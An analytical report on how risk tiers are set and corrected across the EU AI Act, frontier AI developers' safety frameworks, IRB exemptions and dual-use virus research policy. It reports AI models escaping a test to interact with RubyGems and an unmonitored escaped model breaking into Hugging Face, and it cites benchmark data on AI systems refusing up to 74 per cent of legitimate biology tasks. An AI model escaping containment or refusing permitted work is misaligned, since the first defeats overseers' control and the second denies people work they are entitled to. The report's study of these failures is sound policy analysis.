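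Reporting rules may be easier to apply than the rest, but a report can only help regulators respond after the harm. Kwon and Casper note that under the code of practice, providers must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about that breach. According to Soares, however, the Commission has acknowledged that the company failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

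Other laws may cover some of the damage. Soares mentions the EU's directive on product liability, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Gori asked whether that argument should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

### Counting incidents by tier

The share of AI harm that falls outside the Act's strict tiers is unclear, and a few striking incidents cannot establish it. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents taken from news reports, uses a method that could help to estimate it. The dataset assigns each incident one of the Act's four risk levels, one or more subject labels, and one of eight causal labels. The causal labels record whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

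Adding up the incidents labelled limited or minimal risk would give a share outside the Act's strict tiers, but that share would be hard to interpret. The four levels include no option for incidents the Act does not cover, so a model that escapes during testing still has to be given one of them. The Act also classifies a system by its use, while news reports usually focus on what went wrong. Someone who reads that a companion chatbot contributed to a death may label the incident high-risk because of the outcome, even though the Act does not list that use as high-risk. Enough such labels would make the strict tiers appear to cover more harms than they do.

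A more reliable study would have people classify each system from a description of its purpose, without knowing the harm, and would let them answer "outside the Act" or "unclear". Other people would then rate how serious the harm was. The causal label for timing would also be useful, because the dispute over the research exemption concerns incidents before deployment.

The strict tiers could still be useful even if most serious incidents involved systems outside them. Suppose 60 of 100 serious incidents involved such systems, but they made up 90 per cent of all systems in use. The 10 per cent inside the strict tiers would have produced the other 40 incidents, six times as many per system. Regulators would be right to watch that 10 per cent more closely, although most serious incidents would still involve the other systems.

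## How do AI developers' own risk levels go wrong?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models began sorting them into risk levels in 2023, before the AI Act became law. The Act relies on a model's intended purpose or training computation, whereas the companies test what a model can do and add safeguards once it reaches a set level of dangerous capability. Measured capability is a closer proxy for danger than either of those, but it works only while the tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The company that hopes to sell the model also runs the tests, sets the levels and decides what each level requires.

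### The three frameworks

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. One concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The other three concern the development of new weapons of this kind, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research.

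OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, and rates them High or Critical if they are dangerous enough. A model with a High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also sets an earlier alert threshold for each level, meant to warn staff that a model may reach that level before its next full assessment.

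| Developer | Levels in use | Main changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | February: stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models will need, and began publishing regular risk reports |
| OpenAI | High and Critical, in three areas | August: announced that it would revise the framework |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels in four areas | April: added "tracked" levels for lesser but still significant risks in two of the areas, and raised its security standard for misuse risks |

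### Why a company may be unable to rule out a capability

A weak model is easy to classify. If it fails basic questions about laboratory work, it cannot be much help to someone trying to make a weapon, and the developer can stop testing. A pass is harder to interpret, because a model may know the textbook answers and still be unable to guide a beginner through months of practical work. Once every new model passes these quick tests, they are saturated, meaning they no longer separate one model from another.

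Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it rewrote its policy in February. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

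Tests of AI research ability have a similar weakness. In its update log (2026), Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that less would depend on the classification.

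A developer can respond to saturation by writing harder tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model scored 100 per cent on a cybersecurity benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new OpenAI biology test in which a model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. The model cannot have memorised the answers, but 21 experiments are too few to separate similar models reliably, and predicting results is a different skill from helping a beginner to produce them.

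### Two precautionary classifications in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. Writing about such models in 2026, the company described "substantial uncertainty about whether they have definitively passed those thresholds" and called its response "a precautionary approach".

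Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry for much the same reason. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution.

Later evidence has not settled whether either model belonged in the stricter tier. Anthropic's laboratory trial was inconclusive. OpenAI still rates its newest models, released in November 2026, High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, found the larger of them highly capable but not distinctly more so than earlier models, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). But these models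 came out 16 months after ChatGPT agent, so they are poor evidence of what the agent could do.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI resolved a similar doubt within weeks. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Experts had tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. A company can run that experiment safely on its own computers, but nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a beginner release a pathogen.

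### What it costs to classify upward

These decisions follow the rule that, in novel cases, a model gets the safeguards for a level unless the developer can show that it is below that level. Anthropic had moved towards this rule in October 2024, when it began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. The rule suits novel harms because nobody has yet had the chance to collect evidence of them.

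Whether a company should classify a model upward when it cannot rule out danger depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose safeguards cost $1 million and releasing a dangerous model without them would do $50 million of harm. If the safeguards always work, classifying upward is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 2 per cent. If they prevent only half the harm, the probability has to be above 4 per cent. "Cannot rule out" does not specify a probability, so two cautious companies could apply the rule very differently.

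A risk classification can substantially disrupt a developer's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training models for release and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run, which resumed on August 28. New monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the Astra classification and partly in response to its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

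Safeguards can also burden customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic, however, judged that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost.

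The levels also become less informative. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, but found that it could not make a strong case to them while it was uncertain itself. And if every new model passes the quick tests, they will all enter the stricter tier, and people will learn little from its label about which models are most dangerous.

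### Refusals of legitimate biology

A model's level affects how its safeguards treat individual requests, so one classification can lead to many small errors. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could ask it in the same words. A safeguard based only on the wording has to treat both people the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

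LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* measured both kinds of error in 2026. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks for the BioSecBench-Refusal benchmark. Sixty-one tasks were legitimate analyses adapted from published research, and 46 were fictional projects that concealed a biological hazard. The researchers tested 16 configurations on these tasks, each combining an AI model with the software that lets it work as an agent.

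Depending on the configuration, the systems refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the legitimate tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Configurations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. They therefore differed mainly in how often they refused overall, and much less in how well they distinguished the two kinds of task.

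In most configurations, filters outside the model produced most of the refusals. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the filter blocked 40 per cent of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused only 4 per cent. LatchBio suggests that letting a model reason about the risk could help. When the researchers asked agents only to judge whether a task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok, a model from xAI, recognised between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the hazards, up from 13 per cent. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of legitimate tasks rose to 20 per cent. If the set-ups were comparable, the extra reasoning made the model more likely to flag tasks, whether or not they were hazardous. LatchBio calls the estimates preliminary.

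The benchmark's makers, LatchBio and its partner American Wetware, are not neutral. LatchBio makes software for biologists, and Patrick Boyle of American Wetware calls the daily experience of using frontier models for bioengineering "one of frustration". The specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to be hard to recognise as dangerous, so the results do not show how often safeguards stop openly dangerous requests. Many of the legitimate tasks concerned sensitive subjects such as pathogens, so biologists in other fields would probably meet fewer refusals.

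Wrongful refusals appear to be rare across all users, but they could still be common for a few, and a company that looks only at the average could easily miss this. Wybitul cites a wrongful refusal rate of about 0.5 per cent of queries for one of Anthropic's filtering systems, and estimates that only 0.85 per cent of queries concern pathogens. If every wrongful refusal were of a question about pathogens, the system would be refusing about 59 per cent of those questions.

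Wybitul proposes letting users prove their identity or show a biosafety certificate, depending on the subject, to get answers that the system would otherwise refuse. If a company asks for proof only where it would have refused anyway, no legitimate user loses access and some gain it. In *Navigating Dual-Use*, the security company Irregular also recommends options between allowing and refusing, such as answering while monitoring how the person uses the system. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its filters, and OpenAI gives selected defenders more access to Astra. But identity checks create privacy risks, and a researcher in a country without a recognised certificate may be unable to qualify.

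### What the levels miss

A company can have the right risk category and still place a model below it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. A rule to choose the higher category when uncertain would have helped only if someone had doubted the estimate of the model's capabilities.

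Other harms have no risk level. OpenAI's original framework set levels for persuasion, but the company removed them in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would watch for violations after release. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing because the old Critical level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly do severe harm, even if weaker forms of persuasion could not.

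Google DeepMind still has a level for harmful manipulation, so the same model could reach a critical level there and have no corresponding level at OpenAI. OpenAI has since returned to harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers loss of control. The company published it in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU.

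The frameworks also leave out many harms that are not catastrophic in scale. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence, and leaves other problems to the company's usage rules and to research on AI's effects on society. This keeps the policy focused, but a companion chatbot that harms many users one at a time would not reach any of the policy's thresholds.

### Companies can redraw their own levels

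Developers have to revise their levels as they learn more, and they can do so much faster than a legislature. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that 12 developers' policies explained how the company would update them, and eight included conditions for halting development.

When a developer loosens its own safety standard, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it is correcting a mistake or making the standard easier to meet. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that weapons risks came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. The argument is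 plausible, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research again in July 2026. It considers the threshold crossed if AI makes overall progress twice as fast as before. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, but AI tools keep it at that usual pace. AI would then be responsible for half of the progress, but Anthropic now states that this would not count, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect runaway acceleration.

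Anthropic's own classification of a model under this definition also affects whether it must let outsiders examine its reasoning. The company must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. In other cases, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can ask for a review.

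The largest change was to the promise behind the levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone, and argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI preferred this honesty to promises that Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

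All three companies now allow themselves to consider what their rivals do. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. However, OpenAI justified Astra's release by its safeguards. Google DeepMind may consider that other public models are equally capable and have few protections. Anthropic can make a similar argument if its board and the trust approve. Each company may be right that its model adds little to the existing danger, but every release makes it easier for the next company to argue the same.

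## How is a single misclassified case found and corrected?

When an AI developer underestimates its own model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach, outsiders may learn of the mistake only after something has gone wrong. In the three public systems, someone other than the person who first classified an activity can move it to another tier: a review board for a study, a funding agency for a grant, and a market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products on sale) for an AI system. But they have to notice the mistake first. Strict tiers usually require progress and incident reports, so an activity wrongly placed in a lax tier escapes the checks most likely to expose the error.

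### A survey in the wrong tier

Suppose a psychologist plans an online survey of adults about drug use and stores each person's email address with their answers. The psychologist thinks of it as an ordinary survey and marks it exempt. This is a mistake because participants could lose their jobs if their answers leaked. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers and board members, such a survey can be exempt only after a "limited IRB review" of how the researcher will protect privacy and confidentiality.

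The Common Rule does not forbid researchers from exempting their own studies, but many universities do. HHS's *Exempt Research Determination*, which uses the rule's older numbering, explains that the regulations require accurate decisions but do not specify who makes them. OHRP advises against leaving the decision to researchers alone, because they have a conflict of interest. However, it accepts that a university might let them start work as soon as they complete a checklist or web form, if the form leads to correct answers. Georgetown University's *Exempt Research* reserves the decision for IRB personnel. Iowa State University's *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) bases it on the researcher's own answers, but a team cannot use the wizard if any member has a conflict of interest related to the study.

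If an IRB staff member reads the psychologist's application, they will probably notice the email addresses and ask for a review. A reviewer who finds more than minimal risk can send the study to the full committee. Under the rule, studies on the expedited list have been presumed since 2018 to pose minimal risk, so a reviewer who disagrees must record the reason. A single reviewer can demand changes, but only the full committee can reject a study. The survey cannot start in the meantime, so the mistake delays the psychologist but does not harm participants.

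Correction is much harder if the survey has already begun. The full board normally reviews each study it has approved again at least once a year, researchers must promptly report unanticipated problems, and the board can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. Under the rule, none of this applies to exempt studies. Since 2018, most expedited studies have not needed annual review either, unless the board gives a reason for requiring it.

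The psychologist's mistake might still be discovered if a participant complained, or if the psychologist asked the IRB about a change of plan. Some universities also check past decisions. Under the University of Nevada, Reno's *804. Internal Assessment Review*, staff may verify that expedited categories were used properly. HHS has the final say on whether a study it funds is exempt, and OHRP sometimes finds that an institution was wrong. OHRP's list of non-compliance findings, since extended (OHRP, 2009), includes research conducted without the required IRB review. One of the letters about these findings went to Boston University Medical Center in January 2013. But GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* describes federal inspections as limited, so universities cannot rely on them to find every such case.

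A project may go unrecorded if its researcher decides it is not human subjects research. Brown University's *Human Subjects Research Self-Determination Tool* tells researchers who reach that conclusion not to submit the form unless their funder requires documentation. The federal rules allow this, and it saves time, but the university then has no record from which to choose cases to check.

### Do researchers exempt their own studies correctly?

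The most direct evidence comes from a trial of an online questionnaire based on OHRP's decision charts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* describes the trial, which ran at ten volunteer universities from 2014 to 2017. Researchers entered 542 studies, and the universities' IRBs independently reviewed the same studies. Answering the questions took less than 15 minutes on average.

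The tool fully processed only 264 of the 542 studies. It flagged roughly 30 per cent of the 542 for a closer look, for example because they involved children, prisoners or the researcher's own students. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that researchers were struggling with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects".

The tool agreed with the IRB on 81 per cent of the 264 studies, leaving about 50 disagreements. Its developers suggest that agreement might have been as high as 94 per cent after discounting at least 10 disagreements in which a university applied stricter criteria than the rule, and up to 23 in which the researcher misunderstood the exemption categories. Discounting the first group is fair and raises agreement to about 85 per cent. Discounting the second makes sense when testing the software, but not when testing self-exemption, because a researcher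 who misunderstands a category may exempt the wrong study. Only about 39 per cent of all 542 studies went through the tool and received the same answer from it as from the IRB.

The developers do not separate studies that the tool wrongly exempted from those it wrongly held back, although only the first error could hurt participants. They report that the tool failed to screen properly for sensitive subjects, such as crime and substance abuse, when researchers collected identifiable data. The tool could therefore have exempted the psychologist's survey. A revised version refers such studies to the IRB.

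Researchers' motives matter less than one might expect. In Young (2019), *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs*, Christine DeLussey of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia estimates that about 10 per cent of studies arrive as exempt but do not qualify, most often reviews of patients' charts. DeLussey thinks investigators generally want the lowest level of oversight. Erica Heath, a retired IRB director, blames difficult definitions and does not believe that people are "trying to get away with things". The 120 studies that the tool flagged for confusion support Heath's view, though confusion and self-interest can coexist because a busy researcher has little reason to question a convenient reading.

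Hospitals face the same problem when staff decide whether a project is research or quality improvement, the distinction that caused the Keystone dispute. *Self-Certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* reports that formal submissions to one IRB dropped sharply after it let people certify their own projects as quality improvement. Submissions could have dropped because self-certification removed needless paperwork or because staff certified research as quality improvement.

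Mistakes in the other direction, where a study is put in too strict a tier, seem to be concentrated in the lower tiers. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* (Hall, Feske and colleagues, 2020) compared 313 approved studies with OHRP's charts. Of the 140 that had gone to a full board, 97.8 per cent needed that level of review according to the charts, so boards had sent only about three there needlessly. But *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (Loe, Winkelman and Robertson, 2016) examined policies at the top 50 research institutions and found that exempt studies often went through the same process as other research. Researchers who think a board has put their study in too strict a tier can ask it to reconsider, but the Common Rule gives them no appeal to an outside body.

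### A virus that changes during the project

Suppose a virologist applies for federal money to study how an animal virus adapts to cells in a dish. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 requires a written attestation, in which the virologist states that the project is neither dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) nor potential DGOF research. The university confirms this, and one of its officials certifies the application. If the funding agency is considering the proposal, it must check the attestation and look for risks that the university missed. Both the university and the agency can correct the virologist before the work begins, but they rely on the same proposal and may accept the same mistaken forecast.

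Eight months later, one culture produces a variant that infects human airway cells. If the work may be DGOF research, the virologist must halt it immediately and notify the university's contact official, its review committee and the funding agency within 24 hours. If it may be only potential DGOF research, the work should still stop while the virologist and the committee analyse the risks and benefits and inform the agency. The 24-hour deadline does not apply in that case.

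The duty to halt corrects a weakness of the 2017 framework, which focused on proposals. The duty still depends on the virologist recognising what the variant could do. The Australian mousepox team could hardly overlook its result, but a small change in which cells a virus infects is much easier to miss or explain away.

Halting can set the research back even if the variant turns out to be harmless. The policy sets no deadline for deciding whether the work may resume. The national review body has a 90-day target, but the clock starts only when it receives the paperwork, and a team may have to destroy infected animals or cultures before then. The policy also describes no way for a virologist to appeal if they think the agency has classified the project too strictly.

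A false attestation could lead to a lawsuit as well as loss of funding. By mid-January 2027, agencies are supposed to add a term to grants stating that compliance with the policy is material to the government's decision to pay. The term refers to the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly makes false statements to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss. Private individuals can bring these cases and keep part of the proceeds, so a laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false has a financial reason to expose it. An honest but mistaken forecast should not make someone liable, because the Act requires knowledge or reckless disregard of the truth.

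### A recruitment tool that starts to judge

A company might rely on the AI Act's exception for narrow procedural tasks for software that sorts CVs into a database. An update might then make the software label each CV "useful" or "less useful" to the recruiter. The European Commission's draft guidelines specifically exclude this kind of labelling from the exception, so the software would become high-risk even if the company didn't notice.

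According to the draft, the company's record of its original assessment should describe the software's purpose, the listed use it falls under, the exception that applies and why, and why the software does not profile anyone. An official who compares this record with the updated software should spot the problem quickly, but first needs a reason to request the record.

The EU's public database could help outsiders find a misclassified system. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the Commission tried and failed to abolish registration for systems that use an exception. But in their July amendments, the European Parliament and Council removed the provider's short summary of its reasons for claiming the exception from the form, along with the countries where the system is available. Outsiders will still be able to see which exception a company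 claims.

The company's customers are the most likely to notice the error, since the draft encourages them to check the database before they buy. Job applicants are less likely to notice. An employer that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about applicants must tell them so and explain the result if they ask, but neither duty applies if everyone believes the software is outside the high-risk tier. Applicants can complain to the authorities, but only if they suspect that software was involved. Equality bodies can obtain documents that might reveal the error, although under the amended Act they must request them through the market surveillance authority.

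Article 80 applies once an authority has sufficient reason to think that a company has misused an exception. The authority evaluates the software and, if it is high-risk, orders the company to meet the requirements by a deadline. The company must correct every affected copy it has made available in the EU. If it doesn't, the authority can restrict the software or take it off the market. Opening an evaluation does not suspend sales, so employers may keep using the labels in the meantime.

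A case can take longer if a company built the software on its own general-purpose model, because the AI Office now supervises most such systems. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the office to take the case, and the office has up to four months to announce whether it will. Article 80 covers only companies that relied on an exception, so an authority would have to use its general powers against a company that denies having a listed use at all and therefore never registered.

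Article 82 applies when a high-risk system is correctly classified and follows the Act's rules but still poses a risk. For example, software that ranks applicants might meet every requirement yet put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. The authority can order the company to remove that risk. This is a useful safeguard against harms that lawmakers did not foresee, but it covers only high-risk systems. A companion chatbot outside the listed uses is correctly classified as not high-risk, so neither Article 80 nor Article 82 applies to it. Unless the chatbot breaks one of the Act's other rules, an authority would have to use other laws, such as those on product safety.

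Authorities have not yet had to correct such a case, because the classification rules for listed uses do not apply until December 2, 2027. Software already on the market by then will be subject to the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling its labelling tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years without misclassifying anything.

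### Why the error rate is hard to know

Reviewers can learn that a project was in too strict a tier by reading its file, but they seldom open the files of projects in a lax tier. If the psychologist's data leak and a participant loses a job, the participant may never connect the two, and the Common Rule does not require the psychologist to report a problem in an exempt study. Counting known incidents therefore underestimates the harm by an unknown amount.

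One way to find a misclassified case is to check a random sample of the work in the lax tier. Under the 2026 dual-use policy, the national review body "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of negative attestations each year, but it could audit far fewer or none.

Suppose researchers submit 10,000 negative attestations, and the body audits 2,500 of them at random and finds none wrong. If a share *p* of the attestations were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be about (1 − *p*)^2,500. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/2,500, or 0.12 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate. An audit that finds no errors is therefore compatible with about 12 wrong attestations among the 10,000.

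The exact limit is slightly lower because the audit covers a quarter of the set. Each wrong attestation has a 75 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the audit would miss all of them about 6 per cent of the time if there were ten and about 4 per cent of the time if there were eleven. Twelve errors in 10,000 would be an excellent record for questionnaires, but in research on dangerous pathogens one might be too many, and the audit would have a 75 per cent chance of missing it.

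The body could do better by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. If 1,000 of the attestations concerned viruses and bacteria that infect people, it could audit all of those and still have 1,500 audits left for a random sample of the rest. It would then examine every mistaken attestation in that group, although an auditor might still miss the mistake.

An audit compares the auditors' judgement with the original one, and either can be wrong. If auditors recognise only half of the wrong attestations they read, finding none is compatible with about 24 errors instead of 12. If they wrongly reject 1 per cent of correct attestations, they will report about 25 errors in the sample even when there are none. Both problems are realistic, given how often the experts in the Stanford and iGEM study disagreed about how to manage risky projects.

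Agreement between the researcher and the auditor also does not show that a project is safe. Both may make the same wrong forecast, or the project may produce something nobody could reasonably have expected. An auditor may also be right to overturn an attestation for a project that never harms anyone. The studies of exemption have the same limitation. The online tool's 81 per cent measures agreement with IRBs, and Hall and colleagues' 97.8 per cent measures agreement with a chart, so neither figure shows how many participants were harmed.

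### Which way self-interest pushes

Whether errors lead to too much or too little review depends partly on who bears the consequences. A researcher who exempts a survey can start sooner, while the university takes much of the blame if the survey goes wrong. Adrienne Bonilla of the University at Albany told Young that "it will be the university in the headlines". Universities that make the decision themselves therefore tend to be cautious. The CITI Program also thinks that institutions underuse exemptions because they worry about making the wrong call. CITI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells training on how to use exemptions, but Loe and colleagues' evidence of "over-compliance" supports it.

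The dual-use policy gives researchers a strong reason to be cautious too. Suppose the delay and paperwork from declaring a project potentially dangerous amount to a loss of 10 units for a virologist, and losing federal funding for five years amounts to a loss of 500. If a quarter of negative attestations are audited, and every one that an auditor rejects leads to the full penalty, it is worth declaring the project when the virologist thinks there is more than an 8 per cent chance that an auditor would disagree. If only 5 per cent are audited, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. A virologist who makes this calculation is predicting the auditor's opinion, which may not reflect how dangerous the project is. The university has a similar incentive, because the government may treat a researcher's violation as the university's own.

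Under the AI Act, companies mostly have an incentive to choose a lower risk classification. If an authority overrules a company's exception under Article 80, the company must do the work it would otherwise have done at the start. It faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if it misclassified the software to avoid the rules or misses the deadline for correcting it. But intent is hard to prove against a company that has documented a plausible argument, so an unsure company may do better to claim the exception and wait.

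Some companies will still be cautious, because rebuilding a product after customers have bought it can cost more than designing it properly. Authorities could strengthen that incentive by checking registered systems at random, since a company that expects a check has less to gain by waiting. Article 80 lets them use the database for such checks.

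## How are the tiers themselves revised?

An authority can use the EU's database to find recruitment software that a company put in the wrong tier, but a companion chatbot belongs outside the high-risk tier under the AI Act's present categories, however much harm it does. Protecting its users under the Act's high-risk rules would require changing the categories. Each field has formal ways to change its categories, which differ in who can start the process, what they have to prove, and whether activities can move up, down or both.

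### The Common Rule's long revision

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares the Common Rule with 15 other federal departments and agencies, which makes the rule slow to change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule barely changed from 1991 until 2017, although by then much health research relied on databases and stored tissue instead of direct contact with participants. HHS began the revision in July 2011, published a full proposal in 2015 and issued the final rule in January 2017. The new rule took effect in July 2018, and most institutions had to comply from January 2019, seven and a half years after the process began.

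The revision mainly moved work into less strict tiers or out of the rule. It declared that four kinds of activity are not research: journalism and scholarship about particular people (such as oral history), public health surveillance, the collection of evidence for criminal justice, and some national security work. An oral historian who records a veteran's memories no longer has to ask an IRB whether the interview contributes to "generalizable knowledge".

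Two of the new exemptions concern broad consent. Before the revision, a researcher who wanted to reuse identifiable tissue for a purpose the donors had not agreed to had to go back to them for consent, obtain a waiver from the IRB or remove the identifying details. Now a hospital can ask patients once for permission to store their samples and use them in future studies described in general terms. An IRB then checks only a few points, such as whether a new study falls within that permission.

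The agencies also considered widening the rule, which proved harder than relaxing it. Their 2015 proposal would have covered research on all human tissue samples, even those that nobody could trace to a donor, but they dropped this from the final version after many researchers and institutions objected.

The final rule was already out of date when institutions began to follow it. By April 2026 the Congressional Research Service was asking whether it adequately protects people whose data researchers use to develop AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been even slower. In 2016 Congress told HHS to reconcile, as far as possible, the Common Rule with the FDA's separate rules on human subjects. The FDA proposed changes in September 2022 and had not finished them by April 2026.

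### The expedited list of 1998

The list of procedures that a single reviewer can approve is easier to change than the Common Rule, because the health secretary can amend it after consulting other agencies and inviting public comment. HHS published the list in 1998 and kept it when the revised rule took effect. The revised rule requires the secretary to evaluate the list at least every eight years, so the first evaluation was due by July 2026, or by January 2027 if the period runs from the compliance date. It is unclear whether HHS has carried it out.

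HHS has had a detailed proposal to work from since December 2017, when its advisory committee, SACHRP, drafted a replacement for the 1998 list. HHS published the draft, which has 15 categories. Some of the changes adjust a number. The 1998 list lets researchers take up to 50 ml of blood from a child in eight weeks, or 3 ml per kilogram of body weight if that is less. The committee would raise the 50 ml figure to 150 ml, so the limit for a 40 kg child would rise from 50 ml to 120 ml. The 1998 list also rules out X-rays, whereas the committee would allow a dose of up to 0.1 millisieverts, about that of one chest X-ray.

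The committee also gave examples for seven of the categories and stated that a category is not limited to its examples. This might reassure the boards that the National Academies found were more willing to expedite procedures the list names specifically. But the category for drugs and devices, where boards were more cautious, has no examples.

One of the proposed categories could create new errors. It covers "benign behavioral interventions" that do not qualify for exemption because, for example, they deceive people who never agreed to take part. An American team that wanted to repeat the Zurich experiment on Reddit could argue that its study belonged there. The revised rule presumes that listed studies pose minimal risk, so a reviewer who disagreed would have to argue otherwise. But the committee reminded reviewers to assess the risk of every study, and a careful reviewer might well decide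 that an AI posing as a rape victim is not benign.

### Select agents and the four-year review

The select agent list has the shortest statutory review schedule of the dual-use rules. Since 2002, federal law has required the health and agriculture departments to review it at least every two years. They consider how severely an agent affects health, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. In 2012 they added the SARS virus and two haemorrhagic fever viruses, Lujo and Chapare, and removed the fungus that causes valley fever. In a rule that took effect in January 2025, they removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock. Scientists had complained that the listing held back work on animal vaccines.

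Frequent reviews do not guarantee quick decisions. SARS spread around the world in 2003, but the health department did not propose listing the virus until 2009 and took three more years to list it. The delay may partly reflect the burden that listing places on research. Wolinetz (2024), a former White House and National Institutes of Health (NIH) official, told a US Senate committee in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* that the security controls on select agents are so strict that adding an agent can obstruct research on a threat to global health, even if nobody is likely to use the agent as a weapon. Wolinetz considered this a weakness of lists in general.

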